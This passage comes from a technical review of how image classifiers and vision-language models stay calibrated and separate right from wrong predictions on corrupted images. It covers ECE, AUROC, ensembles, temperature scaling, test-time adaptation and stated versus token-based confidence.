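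Two collections of uncorrupted photographs gave similar results. On ImageNet-V2, a newly gathered test set, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen to be difficult, calibration got much worse for the older networks and hardly changed for the newer ones.

The direction of miscalibration also matters when comparing corruption types. ECE has no sign, but overconfidence can't contribute more to it than the error rate, because confidence never exceeds 100%. This makes it possible to detect underconfidence in Sabour and colleagues' results for unadapted networks at severity 5:

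- A small ViT classified 95.5% of the brightness images in CIFAR-10-C correctly, with an ECE of 14.3%. At least 9.8 points of this must be underconfidence. On Gaussian noise its accuracy was only 43.8%, yet its ECE was lower, at 11.3%.
- A larger ViT was right on 65.7% of the fog images in ImageNet-C, with an ECE of 48.1%, so at least 13.8 points must be underconfidence. On glass blur it was right only 35.6% of the time, but its ECE was 5.0%.

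A high ECE at severity 5 can therefore come from entropy that is too high as well as too low, and the larger ViT's entropy on fog may well be too high. Leaving out fog would lower this network's mean ECE over the corruption types from 11.5% to 8.9%.

Knowing a model's architecture does little to help predict any of this on other kinds of images. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation. The amount of training data matters too. *Beyond Accuracy* ranked its encoders once after training on 1% of the labelled data and again after training on 75%. The two rankings agreed fairly well for accuracy (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.75) but poorly for calibration (0.28).

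### Ensembles and temperature scaling under severe corruption

Averaging the predictions of several networks can't raise average confidence above the members' average or lower average entropy below theirs. If one network gives "frog" 0.9 and "lorry" 0.1 and another does the reverse, the ensemble gives each 0.5. Averaging helps most if the members disagree more on badly corrupted images, because the ensemble's confidence then falls where accuracy has fallen. In the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, the ensemble cut the upper quartile of ECE by 62% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on ImageNet. Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain the gain, since doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration at medium to high severity. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

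Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, found the opposite on ImageNet-C. In their ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30 ResNet-50s, calibration error, averaged over all corruption types and severities, rose with ensemble size. The two findings are compatible if the individual networks differed in confidence, because averaging improves the calibration of overconfident networks but pushes networks with reasonable confidence towards underconfidence. Lu and colleagues describe their networks' confidence on ImageNet-C as reasonable, and they cite earlier work in which a temperature below 1 removed the same problem. An ensemble is therefore not a reliable remedy for the effects of corruption.

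Temperature scaling tuned on clean images helps less as corruption gets stronger. It reduced the plain CIFAR-10 network's median ECE by 61% but its upper-quartile ECE by only 38%. On ImageNet, the reductions were 29% and 21%. Lu and colleagues found that temperatures tuned on clean ImageNet images generally did not improve robustness on their three shifted benchmarks, and in a few cases did substantial harm.

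With the newer networks, temperature scaling can be worse than no scaling. It works very well on clean images, where it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, and Hekler and colleagues found that it still helps the newer networks at severities 1 and 2. But it raised EVA's ECE above that of the unscaled network by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. Three more flexible calibration methods also made EVA worse at both severities. The likely reason is that EVA is underconfident on clean images, and calibration removes the underconfidence that would otherwise have offset the loss of accuracy under severe corruption. Someone who expects severe corruption might reasonably leave such a network uncalibrated, though its entropies would then be too high on clean images.

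### Calibration after test-time adaptation

Adaptation can raise accuracy and damage calibration at the same time. Sabour and colleagues compared an existing adaptation method for each of two networks with their own method, which trains small corrections inside a frozen network so that a corrupted image's internal representations move towards those of a cleaner version. At test time, their method adjusts only the strength of the corrections, by minimizing entropy. These are the results on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5:

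| Method | ViT accuracy | ViT ECE | CLIP accuracy | CLIP ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.6% | 10.10% | 35.8% | 6.30% |
| Earlier method (PEA for ViT, BITTA for CLIP) | 75.7% | 18.00% | 42.6% | 14.70% |
| Trajectory alignment, trained without clean images | 74.9% | 9.53% | 47.4% | 5.77% |
| Trajectory alignment, trained with clean images | 78.2% | 8.06% | 48.8% | 5.01% |

Trajectory alignment's ECE is roughly half that of the earlier methods, but much of that gap comes from their poor calibration. Compared with no adaptation, the version trained without clean images lowers ECE by only about half a point. Its main benefit is raising accuracy by 13 points for the ViT and nearly 12 for CLIP without making calibration worse.

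On ImageNet-C, both versions of trajectory alignment have a higher ECE than the unadapted model. For ViT, the ECE is 11.54% without adaptation, 33.44% with the earlier method, and 14.72% and 13.03% with the two versions of trajectory alignment. For CLIP, the figures in the same order are 4.12%, 18.04%, 8.01% and 12.89%. All the experiments used a single training run.

Entropy minimization can't explain all of the earlier methods' poor calibration, because PEA aligns statistics of the network's internal features instead of minimizing entropy. Some of PEA's miscalibration is also underconfidence. On the contrast images of CIFAR-100-C, PEA was 86.4% accurate with an ECE of 20.1%. At that accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 13.6 points of the ECE, so at least 6.5 points must be underconfidence.

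In the version of trajectory alignment trained without clean images, the entropy step lowered the ViT's ECE on ImageNet-C from 17.43% to 14.72% but raised CLIP's from 3.14% to 8.01%. This difference would make sense if the ViT was mostly underconfident and CLIP was not, since lowering entropy corrects underconfidence and worsens overconfidence.

### When calibration survives a shift

A network can stay calibrated when its input images change. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves a condition for this under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label for a given input does not. For the predicted class, calibration carries over from source to target images exactly when, at every level of confidence, both sets have the same average true chance of being classified correctly. For example, the source images on which the network is 80%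 confident must have the same average as the target images on which it is 80% confident.

A network can be calibrated on both clean and corrupted images even if the two sets look different and its accuracy on them differs. Suppose a network is 95% confident on 80% of clean images and 50% confident on the rest, and is right 95% and 50% of the time on those two groups. Its accuracy is 86%. If corruption leaves only 30% of images at the higher confidence, but the network is still right at the same rate in each group, accuracy and average confidence both fall to 63.5%. Average confidence could then serve as an estimate of accuracy. Calibration would fail if the network stayed 95% confident on corrupted images that it often gets wrong.

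The condition preserves bad calibration as well as good. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are numbers that average −0.5 in the source data and 0.5 in the target data. For both −1 and 1, the classifier predicts a probability of 75% when the true probability is 50%. The shift makes 1 more common and −1 less common, but a predicted 75% still corresponds to a true 50%, so the classifier remains equally overconfident.

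Checking the condition requires the true chance of each label, which nobody knows for unlabelled target images. Dong and colleagues estimate it with an additional classifier trained on the source labels, then train the network to make the two averages agree. They tested the method on digits, artwork and sketches, but not on the corruption benchmarks. The estimate is itself a prediction about unfamiliar images, which may explain why the method only partly corrects calibration on large shifts. For a small network trained on two sets of handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers, the method reduced ECE from 61.9% to 21.5%, while calibrating with the true target labels reduced it to 1.0%.

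## Separating right from wrong predictions at a fixed severity

Someone deciding which predictions to accept needs wrong predictions to have higher entropy than correct ones, even among images with equally severe corruption. AUROC for errors measures how well entropy separates the two. As severity rises, this AUROC remains surprisingly stable on ImageNet-C but falls on CIFAR-10-C, where at severity 5 it depends heavily on the type of corruption.

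### The starting point on clean images

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence separated right from wrong predictions fairly well. The AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. The respective error rates were 1.7%, 5.0% and 20.7%, so the separation got worse as the task got harder.

Newer networks have not clearly improved on these figures. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) measured an AUROC of 0.90 for confidence on a CIFAR-10 network with 97.55% accuracy, and a higher one, 0.92, on a CIFAR-10 network with 96.40% accuracy. The AUROC was 0.86 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

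### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C disagree about severity

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen ways of estimating a classifier's uncertainty, from an ordinary network's output to ensembles and dropout. It tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, raising the corruption severity one level at a time. On ImageNet-C, AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant while accuracy fell below 25% at severity 5. On CIFAR-10-C, AUROC fell along with accuracy, which dropped by a similar amount. The main plot shows dropout, and all the other methods followed the same pattern except one that specializes in detecting corruption.

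They suggest that training on ImageNet may preserve the ranking because its images are so varied. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training images. The ImageNet network started from pretrained weights, while the CIFAR-10 network was trained from scratch, and the two also differ in architecture and image size.

The number of classes should also account for some of the gap, because lucky guesses are much more common with ten classes than with a thousand. With ten equally common classes, a prediction unrelated to the image is right 10% of the time, whichever class the network predicts most often. Suppose a network has 28% accuracy because it recognizes 20% of the images and guesses on the other 80%. Its lucky guesses then make up 8 of the 28 points. If entropy is distributed the same way for lucky and unlucky guesses, AUROC can't exceed 0.86, even if every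 recognized image has lower entropy than every guess. With a thousand classes and 25% accuracy, the same ceiling is above 0.99. But lucky guesses cannot explain the whole decline on CIFAR-10-C, since some measured AUROCs are far below 0.86.

The ImageNet-C result also covers all the corruption types together. If the researchers pooled the types at each severity, comparisons between hard and easy types could keep the AUROC from falling at severity 5 even as the ranking within each type got worse. A flat curve is therefore good evidence about a mixture of corruptions at one severity, but weaker evidence about a single type such as impulse noise.

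Mucsányi and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the share of images that the network answers, which is the risk-coverage curve turned upside down. The area under this curve fell with severity, but its lead over plain accuracy grew. They conclude that the uncertainty estimates become relatively better at choosing when to abstain. Much of that growth could be mechanical, because a less accurate network has more room to improve. For a perfect ranking and accuracy a, the lead is

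lead = −a ln a

This is 19 points at 78.5% accuracy, the accuracy of their ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images, and 35 points at 25% accuracy. The lead could therefore nearly double without any improvement in the ranking.

A higher AUROC can also come with lower accuracy. Two "evidential" methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, ranked errors considerably better than the rest on clean ImageNet images, and their advantage grew under corruption. But both networks were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy. AUROC compares a network's errors only with its own correct predictions, so a higher value doesn't mean the network makes fewer mistakes.

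### Results by corruption type at severity 5

The most detailed figures by type come from Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and tested them on all 19 corruption types at severity 5, including the four that the benchmark reserves for tuning. Their baseline detector, Doctor, uses the Gini coefficient of the class probabilities:

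G(p) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²)

Like entropy, the Gini coefficient is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes share it equally. The two usually rank predictions similarly, but not always. A prediction split evenly between two classes has a Gini coefficient of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69. One that gives 0.72 to a single class and spreads the rest evenly over nine others has a lower Gini coefficient, 0.47, but a higher entropy, 1.21. The results below are therefore close but indirect evidence about entropy.

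The last two columns show the share of wrong predictions that pass a cut-off set to accept 95% of correct ones.

| Corruption at severity 5 | AUROC, DenseNet-121 | AUROC, ResNet-34 | Errors accepted, DenseNet-121 | Errors accepted, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.90 | 0.92 | 31% | 30% |
| Saturation | 0.89 | 0.90 | 37% | 31% |
| Snow | 0.81 | 0.84 | 60% | 56% |
| JPEG compression | 0.81 | 0.81 | 58% | 57% |
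| Elastic distortion | 0.80 | 0.81 | 56% | 52% |
| Spatter | 0.78 | 0.83 | 80% | 59% |
| Frost | 0.78 | 0.80 | 62% | 65% |
| Motion blur | 0.78 | 0.78 | 63% | 57% |
| Zoom blur | 0.73 | 0.79 | 72% | 58% |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.74 | 63% | 77% |
| Defocus blur | 0.70 | 0.76 | 75% | 60% |
| Glass blur | 0.72 | 0.72 | 73% | 71% |
| Pixelation | 0.68 | 0.73 | 82% | 70% |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.68 | 68% | 81% |
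| Shot noise | 0.71 | 0.63 | 72% | 86% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.66 | 77% | 75% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.60 | 0.71 | 84% | 72% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.70 | 0.60 | 72% | 85% |
| Impulse noise | 0.62 | 0.63 | 85% | 82% |

Each network's AUROC averages 0.75 over the 19 corruption types. On clean images, a comparable detector reached 0.92 with the DenseNet and 0.93 with the ResNet. Brightness corruption barely lowers the AUROC, while impulse noise removes most of the detector's advantage over chance.

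Entropy generally separates right from wrong predictions worst where accuracy falls most, as Mucsányi and colleagues found for CIFAR-10-C as a whole. Brightness lowered accuracy least for both networks and gave the highest AUROCs. Gaussian blur lowered the DenseNet's accuracy most, by 66 points, and gave it its lowest AUROC. Impulse noise lowered the ResNet's accuracy most, by 72 points, and gave it its second-lowest AUROC, after Gaussian noise.

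The hardest corruption types differ between networks. Gaussian noise is 0.10 worse for the ResNet than for the DenseNet, while Gaussian blur is 0.11 worse for the DenseNet. A figure such as 0.70 for defocus blur therefore applies only to the network it was measured on.

Some of the missing information is still in the class probabilities. Entropy and the Gini coefficient both ignore which classes share the probability, although a split between "cat" and "dog" may signal an error more often than a split between "cat" and "lorry". Dadalto and colleagues' own detector, Rel-U, gives each pair of classes a weight d and computes

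score = Σ_i Σ_j d_ij × p_i × p_j

If every pair of different classes has a weight of 1, this is the Gini coefficient. Rel-U instead learns the weights from labelled clean images, and raises them for pairs that share probability more in wrong predictions than in correct ones. At severity 5, it raised the ResNet's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.82 on fog and from 0.76 to 0.82 on defocus blur. On Gaussian noise it reached 0.61, against 0.60 for the Gini coefficient. Knowing which classes the network confuses on clean images evidently helps with some corruptions but hardly at all with heavy noise.

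Yan and Weng got much worse results from Rel-U on clean images. Its AUROC was 0.81 on their more accurate CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.90 for confidence, and 0.80 on ImageNet, compared with 0.86 for confidence. The CIFAR-10 result may be due to a shortage of errors, because they fitted Rel-U on about 1,000 images and a network with 97.55% accuracy misclassifies only about 25 of them.

Yan and Weng instead use the robust radius, an estimate of how much the pixel values must change before the predicted class changes. Misclassified images tend to have a smaller radius. In their plots for CIFAR-10-C, their method had a higher AUROC than the baselines on all 15 standard corruption types, although they had tuned it only on clean images. The advantage may not carry over to larger images. On clean ImageNet, with a network they had retrained for the purpose, the robust radius had an AUROC of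 0.85, compared with 0.87 for plain confidence.

### Entropy against confidence, margin and energy

Two other scores take as little computation as entropy and confidence. The top-two margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores before the softmax. The energy score uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the class scores, ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)), and a large value is meant to indicate a safe prediction.

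The margin depends only on the top two classes. In the earlier pair of ten-class predictions, one has 0.55 and 0.45 on two classes, and the other has 0.6 on one class and the rest spread evenly. The first looks safer by entropy (0.69 against 1.55), but the second looks much safer by margin (2.60 against 0.20). Energy is the only one of the four scores that changes if a corruption shifts all the class scores by the same amount. Adding 10 to every class score raises the logarithm by 10 but leaves the probabilities, the entropy and the margin unchanged.

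Movahhedrad and colleagues compared these four scores in their audit of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. As noted in the discussion of pooling, 15 of the 18 comparisons between two scores had the same winner in all four corruption families. Nine of the 18 involve entropy, so entropy must have consistently won or consistently lost in at least six of those. The comparison in which the lead reversed at severity 5 was between the margin and the energy score.

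The audit compares AUROCs but doesn't give their absolute values at each severity, so a stable lead could be too small to matter. The researchers also chose the leading score separately at each severity, and the counts don't show whether the same score leads at severities 1 and 5.

Other tests suggest that the differences are usually small. On clean ImageNet images, most of the methods in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark had AUROCs within 0.014 of the ordinary network's. For one method, they compared different ways of turning its output into a single score, including entropy and confidence, and found little difference. Yan and Weng report 0.8644 for confidence and 0.8641 for the Gini coefficient on clean ImageNet.

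Temperature can matter more than the choice of score when a network is badly miscalibrated. Dadalto and colleagues tested an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ECE of 41%. When they set the cut-off on the Gini coefficient to accept 95% of the correct predictions, it also accepted 76% of the errors. After temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 3%, that share fell to 55%. Temperature scaling usually has little effect on ranking, so this is a substantial exception, though they measured it on clean images.

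This is probably because temperature changes how much the improbable classes contribute to entropy. When a network spreads a lot of probability over a thousand classes, the many small probabilities strongly affect entropy. Lowering the temperature shrinks them, and as it approaches zero, entropy and confidence both come to rank images by their top-two margin. Temperature doesn't change how the margin itself ranks images. How entropy compares with the margin therefore depends partly on the temperature, and Movahhedrad and colleagues made that comparison at a temperature of 1.

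### Detecting corruption is a different task from detecting errors

A score can detect corrupted images well but wrong predictions poorly. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as separate problems. Their MNIST classifier had an average confidence of 91% on images of pure random noise, yet confidence still separated the noise from correctly classified digits with an AUROC of 0.90. No prediction on the noise could be right, so this result doesn't show whether confidence can separate right from wrong predictions on damaged digits.

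Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores detect corruption in equal mixtures of clean and corrupted images. Nearly all the methods improved steadily as severity rose on both benchmarks, which makes sense because heavier damage is easier to notice. On CIFAR-10-C, however, the same methods got worse over the same range at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones, so their scores became less useful for deciding which predictions to reject.

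The Mahalanobis method shows the clearest split between detecting corruption and separating right from wrong predictions. It measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images. It was the best detector of corruption at severity 2, probably because the researchers had fitted it on ImageNet-C images of that severity. Ensembles overtook it at severity 3, and by severity 4 it was worse at detecting corruption than the ordinary network. It was poor at separating right from wrong predictions at every severity.

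Mixing clean and corrupted images makes the Mahalanobis method look better at finding errors than it is. Its AUROC for errors rose on such mixtures because it detected the corrupted images, which the network misclassified more often. A reader who saw only the mixed result might wrongly conclude that the method can pick out errors among equally corrupted images. The method could still be useful alongside entropy. On ImageNet, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the ordinary network's uncertainty, so the two carry largely different information. A system could use the Mahalanobis score to flag corrupted images and the network's uncertainty to rank predictions.

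Splitting entropy into parts has not produced such a pair. For an ensemble or a dropout network, the entropy of the averaged prediction is exactly

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement between the members

Disagreement and average entropy had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet for all twelve methods whose prediction entropy Mucsányi and colleagues could split into these two parts. In theory the two should differ, because disagreement should be high on unfamiliar images, while average entropy should reflect images that are ambiguous in themselves. Average entropy was also almost always better than disagreement at detecting corruption, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

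### What AUROC hides when almost every prediction is wrong

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so it does not show how many errors remain among the accepted predictions. The DenseNet was about 90% accurate on the brightness images and 28% accurate on the Gaussian blur images. The cut-off that accepts 95% of its correct predictions accepts 89% of all brightness images and 87% of all Gaussian blur images. This lowers the error rate from 10% to 3.5% on brightness, but only from 72% to 69% on Gaussian blur.

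Even at equal accuracy, AUROC does not show where the entropies of right and wrong predictions overlap. The DenseNet has an AUROC of 0.78 on both frost and spatter, but the 95% cut-off accepts 62% of the errors on frost and 80% on spatter. The detector is therefore much less useful on spatter for someone who wants to keep nearly all the correct predictions.

For cases where errors and correct predictions differ greatly in number, Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. It averages the share of flagged predictions that are errors over every possible cut-off. On MNIST, where errors were rare, it was only 48%, despite the AUROC of 0.97. At severity 5, correct predictions can be the rare ones, so the measure should use the share of accepted predictions that are correct. If only 1.7% of predictions were correct, reversing the proportions on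 MNIST, accepted predictions could be right only about half the time even with an AUROC of 0.97.

Rare correct predictions also make AUROC imprecise. The ResNet-50 in Movahhedrad and colleagues' audit had an error rate of 93% on impulse noise at severity 5, which leaves about 70 correct predictions among 1,000 images. If the true AUROC were 0.7, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.055. Their held-out set had 342 images, with perhaps 24 correct predictions, which would widen the margin to about ±0.09. Differences between two scores on the same images are more precise, because both scores are computed on the same errors. But estimating an absolute AUROC with the same precision takes many more images for a single severe corruption than for a mild one. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 images per condition, so its AUROC figures are much more precise.

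## Stated and internal confidence of vision-language models on degraded images

The networks discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model (VLM) instead takes an image and a question and writes its answer as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A user can look for signs of an error in two kinds of confidence. Stated confidence is what the model writes when prompted to rate its confidence, such as "85%". Internal confidence is calculated from token probabilities. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the calculation uses the probabilities of the tokens it wrote.

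Only internal confidence is comparable to prediction entropy, since both come from output probabilities. A stated confidence is just more generated text, and a model could learn to write "90%" after every answer. For an answer of T tokens, a simple version of internal confidence is

internal confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

where p_t is the probability of token t given the image, the question and the tokens before it. If the model always writes the most probable token, each p_t is the counterpart of a classifier's confidence, with the model's whole vocabulary in place of the classes. The closest counterpart of prediction entropy is the average entropy of these token distributions.

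The comparison is less exact when the model answers in text. Once a model has written the start of a food's name, the remaining tokens are often nearly certain, which raises the average. A three-token name with probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 1 has an internal confidence of 0.83, the mean of the three, although the whole name had only a 50% chance. Synonyms can lower internal confidence, because the model may split its probability between "lorry" and "truck" even though both answers are right.

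### Stated confidence in three older models

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images degraded by Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities. All three models date from 2023 or early 2024 and are now several generations old. The models' makers did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers could study only stated confidence. They used 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, 29 deliberately tricky ones and 13 counting tasks, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

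On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly with severity while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model, corruption and severity. ECE rose most under Gaussian noise, especially for Claude, and only a little under blur and compression. On the tricky questions, accuracy was lower and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened clearly under all three corruptions. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE on both sets.

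The researchers plot these results by severity and tabulate only how well a straight line fits the rise in ECE. On the tricky questions, severity explains 68% to 95% of the variance in ECE, depending on the model and corruption. On the easy ones, the range is 11% to 93%. These percentages don't measure how steep the rise is. Each line is fitted to at most six points, all from the same few images. With 36 questions and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on a single accuracy is about 13 percentage points, so the general trend is much better supported than any one point on it.

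In one example, GPT-4 Vision stated high confidence in wrong answers when asked what was on a sheep. It correctly named an ear tag on the clean image and at severity 1, but at severities 2, 3 and 4 it gave wrong answers with stated confidences of 95%, 100% and 90%. At severity 5 it answered that the image was too noisy to tell.

In the counting tasks, the models were asked to give a range that would contain the true number 95% of the time. Their ranges mostly contained it less than 25% of the time. The models did badly even on clean images, so these tasks provide little evidence about the effect of corruption.

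### Two small open models

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated and internal confidence on the same answers. The study used two models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, whose token probabilities are open to anyone who runs them. Each model named the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways at three severities:

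- JPEG compression at quality 30, 15 and 7
- motion blur with a radius of 2, 4 and 7
- low light, with brightness cut to 50%, 30% and 15% and noise added
- glare, with brightness multiplied by 1.6, 2.2 and 3
- resampling, which shrinks the image to 50%, 30% or 15% of its size and enlarges it again
- rotation by 5, 12 and 20 degrees.

Internal confidence was the average defined above, taken over the answer alone, because including the tokens of the stated number would have mixed internal confidence with stated confidence. The table gives the results for Qwen2-VL-2B at severities 1, 2 and 3. It omits rotation, which never lowered accuracy below 98%. AUROC here is calculated from confidence instead of entropy.

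| Degradation | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 | 9.0% |
| JPEG compression | 99 / 99 / 95% | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.96 | 10.7 / 10.7 / 11.2% |
| Motion blur | 100 / 98 / 93% | – / 1.00 / 0.57 | – / 0.99 / 0.96 | 9.9 / 10.7 / 4.7% |
| Low light | 99 / 92 / 22% | 0.39 / 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.96 / 0.92 / 0.62 | 10.3 / 3.9 / 65.0% |
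| Glare | 98 / 93 / 87% | 0.50 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.85 / 0.91 | 8.0 / 6.1 / 5.5% |
| Resampling | 99 / 95 / 92% | 0.50 / 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.97 / 0.95 | 9.0 / 6.7 / 3.6% |

The model's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its ECE was lower on heavily resampled images than on clean ones because a constant 90% is too low for a model that is 99% accurate and about right for one that is 92% accurate. ECE for internal confidence was roughly 2% to 12% in most conditions and 60.6% in the strongest low light, so ECE barely distinguishes stated from internal confidence.

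Temperature scaling of stated confidence, with the temperature fitted on clean images, cut ECE on clean images from 9.0% to 0.2% but raised it from 65.0% to 75.6% in the strongest low light. The reason is likely the same as for EVA on ImageNet-C.

### Do the models register errors that they don't state?

Many of the AUROCs in the table are much less certain than they look. A model with 99% accuracy on 100 images makes one error, so its AUROC is just the share of correct answers with higher confidence than that error. Ferdous calls the difference between the signals statistically robust in four conditions where the 95% intervals don't overlap, but each of those conditions has a single error. The intervals come from resampling that same error, so they don't reflect how the AUROC would change with a different one.

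The same results include better evidence for the claim. The intervals also don't overlap for low light at severity 2, motion blur at severity 3, and resampling at severities 2 and 3, which have between five and eight errors each. Over the seven conditions with at least five errors, excluding the strongest low light, AUROC averages 0.93 for internal confidence and 0.64 for stated confidence. The errors come from the same 100 photographs, so this is weaker evidence than seven separate tests would be, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

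SmolVLM produced a usable stated confidence in only one of 15 attempts, so its results can test only the part of the claim about internal confidence. Its internal confidence also predicted errors less well, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.77 in the four conditions with more than ten errors.

The study shows that stated and internal confidence can differ sharply in one small model under one prompt. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it included a worked example with a confidence of 85. "Know" is a strong word for the internal result, because ordinary classifiers also tend to give their wrong answers lower probabilities, even though they cannot report on themselves.

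The most alarming result is Qwen2-VL's collapse in strong low light, where accuracy fell by 77 points and internal confidence by only 6, but it did not replicate cleanly. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up with the same model, precision and degradations, reports 60% accuracy in that condition instead of 22% and doesn't explain the difference. The follow-up counts correct replies that consist only of the food's name, but those seem too rare to explain the whole difference. The model omitted its confidence in about 1% of 1,900 replies, or roughly 19, while the two results differ by 38 images in 100. Until someone resolves this, the Qwen2-VL numbers are shaky evidence that internal confidence fails in strong low light, though SmolVLM's result (42% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.54) still supports that claim.

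### Larger models and harder questions

The follow-up also tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, and the smaller model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. These are averages over the clean images and all 18 degraded conditions:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

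The larger of the two 4-bit models has much better internal confidence but only slightly better stated confidence. Compression hardly affects the small model's accuracy but considerably worsens its internal confidence, so checking accuracy alone would miss the harm.

Ferdous then set each model's cut-off on internal confidence so that the model answered 90% of the clean images. With the same cut-off in the strongest low light, the 7B model answered 39% of the images and got all of those right, compared with 80% accuracy over all the images. However, no errors in 39 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The compressed 2B model did worse under the strongest glare, where it answered 65% of the images and got 18% of those wrong.

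Internal confidence looks much less useful on open questions than on picking one of four foods, which is close to ordinary classification. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested a 7B model from the next Qwen generation on 2,000 open questions about clean photographs. The model's internal confidence averaged 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right, for an ECE of 44.3%. Erol concludes that internal confidence can't separate right from wrong answers at all, but this goes too far, because tiny differences near 1 could still rank the answers. Using those differences would first require finding a suitable cut-off within that narrow range.

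In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several scores based on token probabilities ranked long answers by correctness only slightly better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.58 across 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Stated confidence was also near chance. Many tokens in a long answer have nothing to do with whether its main point is right, so averaging over all of them probably obscures the useful ones.

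Internal confidence is usually unavailable for the leading commercial models, so researchers sample several answers and measure how much they disagree. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both these disagreement scores and token-based ones. The researchers altered pictures of simple shapes, or the questions about them, and looked for answers that changed from right to wrong. The rise in uncertainty after the alteration separated these from other answers with a median AUROC of 0.60. Uncertainty on the altered input alone did better, at 0.69. Both are far below Ferdous's figures, so much of the success on food photographs may come from the task.

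### Stated confidence in newer models

Newer commercial models still give confident wrong answers more often when the input gets worse. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, asked four models to label each answer as low, medium or high confidence. The questions combined text, sound and images or video. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 11.5% of its wrong answers as high confidence on intact inputs, 16.5% when some of the words were deleted, and 23.2% when heavy image noise was added as well. Adding the noise increased this share by 4 to 7 percentage points in all four models. With both kinds of damage, each model still labelled more than two thirds of its wrong answers as low or medium confidence, which is much better than stating 90% confidence every time.

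A model could also warn users by predicting how much its accuracy will fall in a given condition. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested this by showing models three example questions at one level of degradation. It compared their predictions with a baseline, the average drop in accuracy of other, openly available models. Across four kinds of degradation, the predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 2 and 3 points less accurate than the baseline, while those of the open models were 15 points less accurate on average. The two commercial models therefore seem to be good at predicting which degradations are hard in general, but other models' results are still a slightly better guide to how their accuracy will fall than their own predictions.

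Stated confidence may be poor partly because it depends little on what the model has just written about the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the description and reasoning written by Qwen3-VL-8B. In roughly 64% to 73% of cases, the distribution of the model's stated confidence in what it saw hardly changed. Training the model to be better calibrated raised that share to 70% to 79%.

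### Refusing to answer

A VLM can also decline to answer, which is the right response if the damage has hidden the object. Borszukovszki and colleagues found that models that refused more often could have better accuracy and ECE. GPT-4 Vision, for example, refused far more of the tricky questions than the other two models and was the best calibrated. However, they left refusals out of both measures, so some of the improvement comes from excluding questions the model would have got wrong. Suppose a model answers 30 questions with 90% confidence and gets 15 right, for an ECE of 40%. If it refuses ten of the questions it would have got wrong, it gets 15 of 20 right and its ECE falls to 15%, though its stated confidence is still 90%. Refusals can't explain all the differences in ECE, since the three models refused at similar rates on the easy questions under Gaussian noise but had different ECEs.

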